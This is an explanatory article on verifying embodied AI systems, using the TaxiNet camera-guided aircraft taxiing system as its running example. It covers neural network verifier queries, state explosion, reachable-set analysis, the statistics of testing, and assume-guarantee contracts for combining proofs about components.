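# Neurosymbolic and compositional verification of embodied AI

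## What an embodied AI system is made of and what it means to verify one

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses the physical world, decides what to do using at least one component trained on data, and acts on that world. Each action changes what the machine senses next. Self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots are examples. Verifying such a system means showing that it, or a mathematical model of it, has a precisely stated property, most often that it never does a particular dangerous thing.

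Since at least 2020, researchers have studied a small example, an aeroplane that uses a camera to steer itself along the painted centreline of a taxiway. Boeing developed the system as an experiment for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Strictly, TaxiNet is the neural network that reads the camera images, but people also use the name for the whole system.

### One turn of the loop

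*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a forward-facing camera on an aeroplane's right wing that photographs the pavement ahead. In the version studied in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), each picture is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through 24 layers, which are successive stages of arithmetic, and produces two numbers. One is the cross-track error, the aeroplane's distance in metres from the centreline. The other is the heading error, the angle in degrees between the aeroplane's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The aeroplane moves, the camera photographs a slightly different stretch of taxiway, and the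 cycle repeats.

*SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, supplies concrete numbers for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Its controller sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the offset minus 0.44 times the heading error. Suppose the aeroplane is 5 metres off the line and points 10 degrees away from it. It is then drifting sideways at almost 0.9 metres per second, and with perfect estimates the controller orders a steering angle of −8.1 degrees, back towards the line. But the estimates are not perfect. On 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found average errors of about 1.2 metres in offset and 7.9 degrees in heading. If both errors happened to fall on the low side, the controller would order only −3.8 degrees, less than half the correction needed. (The two sets of figures come from different versions of the system, so this is an illustration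 and no more.)

Whether a wrong estimate is dangerous depends on what follows. The next image still shows the aeroplane off the line, and the network may read that one correctly. A single bad estimate may therefore do no harm, but a run of modest errors in the same direction can take the aeroplane onto the grass. So even a high accuracy figure for the network is not enough to determine whether the aeroplane is safe.

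Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, write the loop as four components, each with defined inputs and outputs:

- The sensor takes the true state *s* and produces a reading *r*, here an image. The result also depends on an environment condition *e*, such as bright or dark light.
- The perception network computes an estimate *y* = *p*(*r*).
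- The controller computes a command *u* = *g*(*y*).
- The dynamics, meaning the physics of the rolling aeroplane, give the next state *s′* = *f*(*s*, *u*).

Of the four components in their model, only the sensor involves chance. The same spot on the taxiway can yield many images, depending on sun, cloud and rain, so the loop as a whole behaves randomly.

TaxiNet is a simple and by now old system. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, treat it as a foundational baseline and note that it reports only the aeroplane's offset from a line, not its location on the airport. They still call autonomous taxiing an unsolved problem. TaxiNet's simplicity is useful for verification, because a method that fails on a system that estimates two numbers to follow a straight line is unlikely to work on a car at a junction.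 Researchers still use it this way. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, uses aircraft taxiing as one of its two case studies.

### What "safe" has to mean

A proof needs a more exact target than "the aeroplane taxis safely", and the vocabulary for stating one is fairly small.

A *state* is everything the model records about the system at one instant. For TaxiNet, it is the true cross-track error and the true heading error. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one possible run, though some models list events, such as commands and estimates, instead. A *property* divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is acceptable. A *safety property* requires some condition to hold at every point of every trace, so a single violation refutes it. Equivalently, it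 requires that the system can never reach a state in a designated error set.

Fremont and colleagues report that Boeing's main requirement was for the aeroplane to always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues used two looser limits, also from their industrial partner. The aeroplane must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, which would mean leaving the taxiway, or more than 35 degrees off its direction, from which recovery would be difficult. An aeroplane that drifts 3 metres from the centreline satisfies the 8-metre limit but violates the 1.5-metre one, so the claim that TaxiNet is safe is true or false only relative to a specified limit.

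All these limits concern the true state, which the controller never receives. A companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), notes that the network's outputs always lie inside the safe range because its designers scaled them that way. The aeroplane can therefore leave the taxiway while the network still outputs a position inside that range.

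"Always" also needs a time limit, or an explicit statement that there is none. A *finite-horizon* guarantee covers a fixed number of steps or seconds, while an *infinite-horizon* guarantee covers the whole run, however long it lasts. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple infinite-horizon theorem about a car in a crosswind. The car stays on the road forever, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 in each unit of time and the sensor's error stays within 0.25 units. Checking future steps one at a time cannot prove such a theorem, so proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system cannot leave in a single step.

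How much the difference matters depends on the machine. Taxiing always ends, so a finite horizon longer than any real taxi run would arguably be enough. A finite horizon is harder to justify for a medical device that regulates a patient's body for years, like the one in Daggitt and colleagues' main case study.

### Testing, verification and certification

Fremont and colleagues tested an early TaxiNet in X-Plane, a flight simulator. They let the system steer for 30 seconds in each of more than 4,000 runs, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and the aeroplane's starting position. Because the aeroplane could start up to 8 metres from the runway centreline, they relaxed the requirement so that it only had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

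The tests also helped explain the failures. When the researchers replayed failing cases with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aeroplane met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller. One cause was the aeroplane's own shadow, which moved across the picture on clear afternoons. After the researchers retrained the network on a wider range of images, the aeroplane left the runway in 0.6% of runs with the best general-purpose version.

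That is a large improvement, and testing of this kind is indispensable. But even 4,000 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,300, and only for conditions drawn from the same mix of weather, light and starting positions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that testing covers only the cases that were run, while formal verification provides a mathematical proof for every input in a specified region, including those nobody thought to try.

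A limitation of verification is that a proof covers only a model of the system. If the equations for the aeroplane don't account for a flat tyre, the aeroplane may veer off course even though the theorem holds.

Certification is a decision by an authority or assessor to accept or reject the claim that a system is safe enough to operate. The evidence may include both proofs and test results, but the assessor also has to judge things that no proof establishes, such as whether 8 metres was the right limit for this taxiway and whether the model resembles the aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) stated that existing methods could neither verify nor certify aircraft systems with learned components. Three years later, Păsăreanu and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful and suggested that regulators could examine the failure probabilities computed in the group's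 analysis.

### The question a neural network verifier answers

For the network alone, specialised tools exist, and they all answer much the same question. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, state it for a network *f*, a set of inputs *P* and a set of outputs *Q*:

∃*x*. *x* ∈ *P* ∧ *f*(*x*) ∈ *Q*

The tool must determine whether any input *x* in *P* produces a network output in *Q*. *Q* normally describes the bad outputs, so the hoped-for answer is no. If the tool finds such an input, it reports SAT, for "satisfiable", and returns the input as a counterexample. If it establishes that none exists, it reports UNSAT, and the network behaves properly on all of *P*. It may also run out of time without reaching an answer.

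For TaxiNet, one might start with a photograph taken 2 metres left of the line. Let *P* contain every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and let *Q* contain every output whose estimated offset is wrong by more than a metre. UNSAT then means that no disturbance of that size, whether sensor noise or deliberate tampering, can make the estimate wrong by more than a metre.

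The two answers require different amounts of trust in the tool. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer depends on the tool's own code being correct, and Elboher and colleagues point out that verifiers have had bugs. Their remedy is to make the tool output a proof that an independent program can check, although such proofs can become enormous. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the field's annual competition, which gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

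*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the standard query language for verification tools had no formally defined syntax or meaning, so different tools accepted incompatible variants of it. It also didn't let users specify whether a tool should reason about exact real numbers or about the rounded arithmetic that computers perform. The paper's new version of the language fixes both problems.

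But *P* and *Q* do not describe the aeroplane, the controller or the next image. A verifier could therefore return UNSAT for a thousand photographs without establishing whether the aeroplane stays on the taxiway.

### Neural parts, symbolic parts

*Neurosymbolic* verification aims to close that distance. People use the word "neurosymbolic" for both a kind of machine and a kind of proof.

A neurosymbolic machine joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or programs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the union of machine learning's statistics with the rigour of logical reasoning, and allows the symbolic part to be any computer program. The taxiing aeroplane meets this broad definition because it pairs a trained network with a hand-written controller. Nearly every robot on the market meets it too, so the label by itself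 is little help in judging safety. A narrower property is more useful to a verifier, namely that the signal between the network and the rest of the system has a meaning a person can write down, such as "metres from the centreline". The activation of a neuron in the network's twelfth layer generally has no such meaning.

When it describes a proof, "neurosymbolic" means that the analyst examines the network by measuring its errors statistically or running a neural network verifier, reasons about everything else by logic, and then combines the results. A machine can be neurosymbolic without having been verified this way. For example, the simulator tests on TaxiNet involved no logical proof. *NeuroStrata* (2025) connects the two meanings by proposing that engineers build autonomous systems from neural and symbolic parts so that they are easier to test and verify.

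Daggitt and colleagues write the system that such a proof covers as W(S(N)), where N is the neural network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is the world in which the software runs. The goal is to prove Φ(W(S(N))), where Φ is the safety property. For the aeroplane, N is the TaxiNet network, S is the steering controller, and W includes the rolling aircraft, the taxiway, the camera and the weather. People can write S and W as programs and equations whose terms have meanings, such as speed or distance, and can reason about them step by step. N is a long list of trained weights, which lack such meanings and can't be reasoned about in this way.

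The notation fits some systems better than others. In Daggitt and colleagues' crosswind example, N is itself the controller and takes two sensor values as input. TaxiNet takes images as input, so W must also model how a position on the taxiway becomes an image. Engineers have long had good equations for how wheels roll, but it is much harder to find one for how wet tarmac looks at a given time of day.

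In October 2025, *Call for Papers* (Ruchkin, 2025) announced a programme at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference, on testing and formally verifying autonomous vehicles, drones and robots. The resulting agenda, *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026), treats end-to-end verification of such systems as computationally intractable. It recommends reasoning about them one module at a time, with each module's guarantee depending on stated assumptions about the others. Because the real world may violate those assumptions, it also calls for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it holds that reliability must be re-established throughout a system's life.

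The agenda proposes a research direction and reports no experiments. Zheng and colleagues observe that failures often arise from how modules interact, which is a problem for their own proposal because checking each module separately is most likely to miss those failures. They nevertheless bet that separate guarantees about perception, planning and control can combine into a guarantee about the whole machine if the assumptions between them are made explicit.

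## Why checking the whole system at once fails

Splitting a system into parts risks missing failures that arise between them. It is worth doing only because no tool can take TaxiNet's camera, network, controller and aircraft together and prove that the aeroplane never leaves the taxiway. Some of the obstacles concern computing time and may shrink as algorithms improve. But there is also no formula for what a camera sees, and that would remain a problem even on an infinitely fast computer.

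### Too many states to list

The most direct method is to list every state the system can be in and follow every possible step from each one. This works for small digital circuits and communication protocols. But when components run together, their state counts multiply.

Suppose a model records an aeroplane's offset from the taxiway centreline to the nearest centimetre, up to 8 metres either side, and its heading to the nearest tenth of a degree, up to 35 degrees either way. The model has about 1.12 million states (1,600 × 700), which a laptop can handle. With a second aeroplane on the same taxiway, every state of the first can occur alongside every state of the second, so there are about 1.25 trillion combined states. A third aeroplane brings the total to more than 10^18. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

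Adding a camera makes the whole system far harder to check than adding another aeroplane does. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible values, or about 10^24,082. TaxiNet's colour images contain 216,000 numbers each, so there are about 10^520,180 possible images.

A proof can still cover a huge number of inputs without checking each one. Algebra shows that *x*² is never negative without trying any value of *x*, and neural network verifiers also work on whole sets at once. For TaxiNet, a set of images defined by a lowest and a highest value for each pixel takes only 432,000 numbers to write down, however many images it contains. The hard part is working out what the network does to such a set.

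### Case splits inside the network

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from *ReLU* neurons. Each neuron sums its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sign of every neuron's *z* were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and standard methods would answer the query quickly. But over a large set of inputs, a neuron's *z* is often positive for some inputs and negative for others.

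Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The claim to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate puts the sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases that together prove it. If *x* is at least 0, the first neuron outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so the sum is again at most 1.

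With *n* undecided neurons there may be 2^*n* cases. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test set of networks that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. In practice, verifiers avoid most of these cases by skipping neurons that stay on one side of zero for the whole input set and dropping a case as soon as a rough estimate settles it. This is called *branch and bound*, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine it with fast estimates computed on graphics processors.

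The shortcuts are not guaranteed to be enough. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, note that the verification problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. One of the competition's test sets, made of 3-SAT problems rewritten as ReLU networks, shows why. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 exactly when that clause fails. With one such neuron per clause, and a few more to reject inputs between 0 and 1, the network can be built so that its output can reach 1 exactly when all the clauses can be true together. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

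Until recently, most researchers would have added that 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that the work grows by some constant factor with each extra variable. An OpenAI model refuted this claim, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables. NP-completeness is therefore no longer a reason to say that verification must take exponential time.

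The refutation has had little practical effect on verification so far. For a million variables, √log *n* is only about 3.7, so the new algorithm would still need about e^269,000 steps, ignoring constants. No one knows whether an algorithm exists whose running time grows only as a power of *n*, which is the P versus NP question.

### How large a network current tools can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. When researchers first posed the 186 ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The strongest tool overall, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%.

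That figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the queries concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (trained weights). Results for particular groups of networks are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
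| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

A query counts as "solved" when the tool reaches a correct answer, even if that answer is that the network misbehaves. α,β-CROWN solved 152 CORA queries, 127 of them by finding a counterexample. The CIFAR-100 rate understates what the tools can do, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these queries, left out images that a simpler method could already verify.

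In a fairer test, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 unfiltered images for each of six networks specially trained to be easier to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 queries, and on 14% of those for the worst-affected network. That network classified 85% of the images correctly, but the tool could prove the network's answer stable under small disturbances for only 60%. Kaulen then picked 60 queries to cover a range of difficulty, including many that had timed out, and the best tool in the competition solved 63% of them.

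The disturbances in these queries are also very small. In the MetaRoom tests, a robot's camera moves on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre while it looks at an object indoors. An aeroplane taxiing at 5 metres per second covers that distance in two millionths of a second.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that covers an unusually wide range of networks, and its results show how slow exact verification can be. On 40 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 15 minutes each, the exact method proved 17 properties, found 6 violations and ran out of time on the other 17. The approximate method averaged under a second per query and proved 19, but left 15 undecided. On OVAL21, a set of image-classification queries, the approximate method found 10 violations but proved none of the 30 properties. The tool also proved 7 of 10 properties of a network that classifies four-frame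 videos of handwritten digits. Other tools do better on ACAS Xu, so some of these failures are due to NNV3's methods rather than the problem itself.

NNV3 does not yet support attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind large language models. Other tools do, but only on a small scale. The competition includes two image transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, which their designers kept shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. A robot model with 3 billion parameters would be about 40,000 times as large as the larger one. Corsi and colleagues conclude that no existing verifier comes close to handling modern foundation models, the large pretrained networks that robots increasingly use to interpret images and instructions.

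This gap may narrow quickly. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, solved only 56 fewer queries than the winner, and its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Researchers have also had some success splitting a single large network into blocks, as in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. But for foundation models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points to severe difficulties with specification as well as scale. Before a tool can check a model that takes any image and any sentence, somebody has to write down what the right output is.

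### No formula for what the camera sees

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would still need a set of inputs, *P*, to check. For the taxiing aeroplane, the natural choice is every image the camera could take from any position on the taxiway, at any hour and in any weather. Nobody can write that set down, because no formula separates the arrangements of 216,000 numbers that the camera could produce from those it could not.

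The usual substitute, all images within a small distance of a given photograph, is a poor match. It contains vast numbers of speckled images that no camera would produce. It also leaves out the photograph the same camera would take from the same spot ten minutes later if a cloud had covered the sun, because nearly every pixel would have changed by more than the permitted amount. A proof about the first photograph therefore does not apply to the second.

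Checking the property over every possible image instead avoids the need to describe which images to include, but it makes the property false. These images include photographs of the left side of the taxiway altered just enough to make the network report the right side. No network could pass such a test, and we would learn nothing about the aeroplane from a failure.

A more promising substitute is to train a second network to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind, LinearizeNN, for a taxiing aeroplane. The image generator takes the aeroplane's offset, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes the image directly to the network that steers. The verifier can then treat the two networks as one with four inputs instead of many thousands, and the set of all inputs becomes a four-dimensional box.

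The gain in tractability is evident in a related benchmark, where one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 queries, so a network's size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

However, such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. In LinearizeNN, two numbers have to represent all variation in light, weather and surface. In the simulator tests on TaxiNet, one cause of failure was the aeroplane's own shadow on clear afternoons. If the generator's training images had contained no such shadows, it would probably never produce one, and the proof could succeed even though the real aeroplane would veer off. Ruling this out would mean showing that the generator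 can produce every relevant image, which requires the description that was missing in the first place.

### Errors that grow around the loop

Even a controller that reads exact numbers instead of images is hard to verify in a closed loop. The standard approach is to compute the *reachable set*, all the states the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. If that shape contains no unsafe states, the system can't reach one in that time. But each step of the computation starts from the previous step's enlarged shape, so the excess can build up.

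For example, suppose an aeroplane starts within 1 metre of the line, on either side, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back. After ten steps it is within a millimetre of the line. A crude tool might keep the range of positions and the range of corrections but drop the link between them. Positions run from −1 to 1 and corrections from −0.5 to 0.5, so the tool has to allow for an aeroplane at 1 metre receiving a correction of +0.5, which moves it further from the line. The computed range grows to 1.5 metres either side after one step and to almost 58 metres after ten, so the tool cannot show that the aeroplane stays on the taxiway, even though the controller is excellent.

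Real tools use more elaborate shapes that preserve much of the link between state and command. The annual ARCH-COMP competition shows what these tools can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and their inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, never images. The time horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

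Many of the benchmarks are now routine. All four tools proved, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, that a car with a neural cruise controller keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows down. Others are still difficult:

- The longest benchmark involves a spacecraft that approaches another for 40 seconds and must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool, CORA, "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. The full benchmark is still unsolved.
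- A quadrotor drone has to reach a given height and stay there, over a horizon of 5 seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach managed only a starting range one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the original volume.
- In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors have 500 chances to accumulate. CORA succeeded after it cut every starting range to 40% of its width.

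Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the spacecraft benchmark to its curved speed limit. This can't be the whole explanation, since the limit doesn't affect how the spacecraft moves and so should not make its reachable set grow uncontrollably. For CartPole, they point to the frequent control steps, which fits the small example above. They also report that the tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks.

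The choice of controller also affects verification time. The competition includes two controllers for the same navigation task, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second. Engineers can therefore avoid some of the difficulty by designing controllers with verification in mind.

Growing sets also explain why these tools seldom prove anything about an unlimited run. If the reachable set after some number of steps fit inside the starting set, and no step on the way was unsafe, the system would be safe forever, but a set that keeps growing never fits. Daggitt and colleagues observe that automatic analyses of the whole loop usually give guarantees only for bounded horizons, and that performance drops rapidly as the horizon or the system's complexity grows. Such tools would not help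 them prove their infinite-horizon theorem about the car in a crosswind.

### Testing the whole system instead

Testing avoids all of these obstacles. A test needs no list of states, the computation it takes does not depend on how many neurons are undecided, and on a real taxiway the images come from the actual scene. Testing also exercises the whole loop, including the places where components meet, but it requires many runs.

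If the system fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires roughly *n* = 3/*p* runs. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 runs in total to support the same claim. A target of one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure.

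Simulating 300,000 runs is feasible. At 30 seconds each, the length of the TaxiNet simulations, they would take 104 days on one machine and under three hours on a thousand. But the simulated images are synthetic, so the result depends on how closely they resemble real ones. The same number of runs on a real taxiway would take more than eight years at 100 runs a day.

The runs also have to be independent and representative. A thousand runs on one sunny afternoon all share the same weather, so they provide almost no evidence about how the system performs in fog. Corsi and colleagues write that for systems that must be extremely reliable, the amount of testing required is infeasible, and failures may still appear under conditions that the tests did not include.

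Sampling can take less computation than a proof, but it supports a weaker claim. Tumlin and colleagues include a statistical mode in NNV3 for networks that are too large for a proof, and applied it to three properties of a small object detector. The mode uses 9,230 samples per property to compute a set of outputs and establishes, with 99.9% confidence, that the output for a new input has at least a 99.9% chance of falling inside that set. Each analysis took about two minutes. But a 0.1% chance of falling outside the set is high for a machine that processes images all day, and the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

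Whole-system testing is weakest when the system changes. The 300,000 runs are evidence about one combination of network, controller and aircraft, so they don't cover the new system if engineers retrain the network. TaxiNet's improvement after retraining showed that a new version can behave very differently from the old one, and the next change could make it worse. A proof about part of the system can reduce the number of new runs needed. Without one, a team that retrains its network every month would need 3.6 million failure-free runs a year to keep making the same claim, and would have to retest the steering code each time even if it had not changed.

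## How guarantees about parts combine into a guarantee about the whole

How well TaxiNet steers depends on the network's estimates, so a proof about the steering code has to assume something about them. The usual solution is to prove that the steering works for any estimates that meet a stated condition, and to show separately that the network's estimates meet it. The proof about the steering code then does not depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid when the network is retrained.

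### The basic rule

Components often behave properly only in certain surroundings, as Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) point out. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* deals with this by writing the required surroundings down as an assumption. Its simplest rule has two premises:

1. Component M1 satisfies property P in every run where assumption A holds.
2. Component M2 satisfies A in every run, whatever it is connected to.

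The conclusion is that M1 and M2 running together always satisfy P.

This is sound because M1 and M2 both take part in any run of the combined system. M2 takes part, so A holds by the second premise. M1 takes part and A holds, so P holds by the first premise.

The argument holds only if each component still behaves as its model allows once it is connected to the others. Software usually meets this condition, but hardware may not. For example, a steering motor might draw so much current that the camera's images flicker, which the camera's model doesn't include.

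The rule can save a lot of work because the checker doesn't have to examine the combined states. The two taxiing aeroplanes have about 1.25 trillion combined states, but checking the aeroplanes one at a time involves only about 2.24 million. The saving shrinks if A takes many states to describe, because the checker has to track those alongside M1's own.

Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) give a version of the rule that can be chained. The notation {*f*} M {*h*} means that M delivers *h* whenever *f* holds. If {*f*} M1 {*h*} and {*h*} M2 {*g*} are both true, then so is {*f*} M1//M2 {*g*}, where M1//M2 is the two components running together. A longer chain can link clear weather to accurate estimates, accurate estimates to timely braking, and timely braking to a car that doesn't hit anything.

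### A car that brakes in time

A car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Full braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A sensor estimates the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds, in which time the car travels 1 metre, and each estimate is accurate to within 0.5 metres. The controller applies full brakes at the first estimate of 11.5 metres or less and keeps them on until the car stops. If the car starts more than 11 metres away, it never touches the obstacle.

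At the last sample before the controller brakes, the estimate is above 11.5 metres, so the true distance is above 11. The car travels 1 metre before the next sample, which leaves more than 10 metres, enough to stop. If the controller brakes at the first sample, the starting distance also leaves enough room. The controller cannot brake too late, because whenever the true distance is 11 metres or less, the estimate is at most 11.5 metres, which triggers braking.

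The threshold is therefore a sum of three distances:

threshold = stopping distance + distance travelled between samples + largest sensor error = 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5 metres

This proof relies on only one fact about the sensor, the figure of 0.5 metres, so the sensor could be a radar, a laser or a neural network with a billion weights.

If engineers replace the sensor with one whose error is at most 0.3 metres, every step of the proof still holds, because an error of at most 0.3 metres is also at most 0.5 metres. Nobody has to reread the controller's code or repeat the brake tests. A threshold of 11.3 metres would now be enough, so the car has 0.2 metres to spare.

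A sensor with an error of up to 0.8 metres breaks the proof. If the true distance is 10.75 metres and the sensor reports 11.55, the controller doesn't brake. At the next sample the car is 9.75 metres away, which is too close to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 1.6 metres per second. To restore the guarantee, the engineers have to raise the threshold to 11.8 metres and recheck the controller, but not the brakes. With the new threshold, the car may brake when it is really 12.6 metres away and stop 2.6 metres short of the obstacle.

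But the proof can fail without a collision occurring. With the old threshold, the 0.8-metre sensor causes a collision only if it takes a sample when the true distance is between 10.7 and 11 metres and overestimates that distance by more than 0.5 metres. Samples are 1 metre apart, so about three approaches in ten would include a sample in that range, and on most of those the error might well be small. Assume-guarantee proofs allow for the worst value at every interface, even if the worst values rarely or never coincide, so they can fail for systems that are safe in practice.

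*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification tool and applies it to a more realistic version of this problem, in which a car with automatic emergency braking drives behind another vehicle. It divides the system into perception, control and the vehicle's actuator. The controller also brakes at a threshold that allows for sensor error.

### Contracts, refinement and composition

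A *contract* is a pair C = (A, G) that attaches an assumption A and a guarantee G to one component. A run satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true of it, that is, if either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A component satisfies the contract if all its runs do. For the braking car, the contracts might be:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Clear weather | Every estimate is within 0.5 metres of the truth |
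| Controller | None | Full brakes from the first estimate of 11.5 metres or less until the car stops |
| Car | Dry road | Speed is at most 10 m/s, and full brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |

Fog violates the contract's assumption, so this sensor satisfies its contract in fog whatever it reports. A contract is therefore useful only if someone checks that its assumption will hold where the car drives.

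*Refinement* determines when one contract can replace another. C₁ refines C₂, written C₁ ≼ C₂, if

(A₂ ⇒ A₁) and ((A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂))

in every run. As Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, put it informally, C₁ assumes less than C₂ and guarantees more. They prove that any component that satisfies C₁ also satisfies C₂. If the surroundings meet A₂, they also meet A₁, so the component delivers G₁, which under A₂ is at least as strong as G₂.

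The 0.3-metre sensor refines the original contract if it achieves that accuracy in all clear weather. If it does so only in daylight, it does not refine the contract, because it adds an assumption that the original did not have. A more accurate part can therefore be an invalid replacement, and comparing only accuracy figures would miss the problem.

*Composition*, written C₁ ∥ C₂, gives the contract of two components running together:

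- The guarantee is (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂), so each component honours its own contract.
- The assumption is (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂).

The last two parts of the assumption describe cases where a component breaks its contract. A correct component never does this, so including these cases does no harm, and it allows one component's assumption to be dropped when the other component guarantees it.

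For example, let W stand for clear weather, E for accurate estimates and N for no contact with the obstacle. The sensor's contract is (W, E). The controller and the car together have the contract (E, N), if we take the dry road and the starting distance for granted. The formula gives the assumption

(W ∧ E) ∨ (W ∧ ¬E) ∨ (E ∧ ¬N)

The first two parts together amount to W, because the estimates are either accurate or not. Clear weather is therefore enough, and we no longer have to assume accurate estimates. In clear weather, the guarantee implies E and then N, so the composed contract refines (W, N), the contract we wanted for the whole car.

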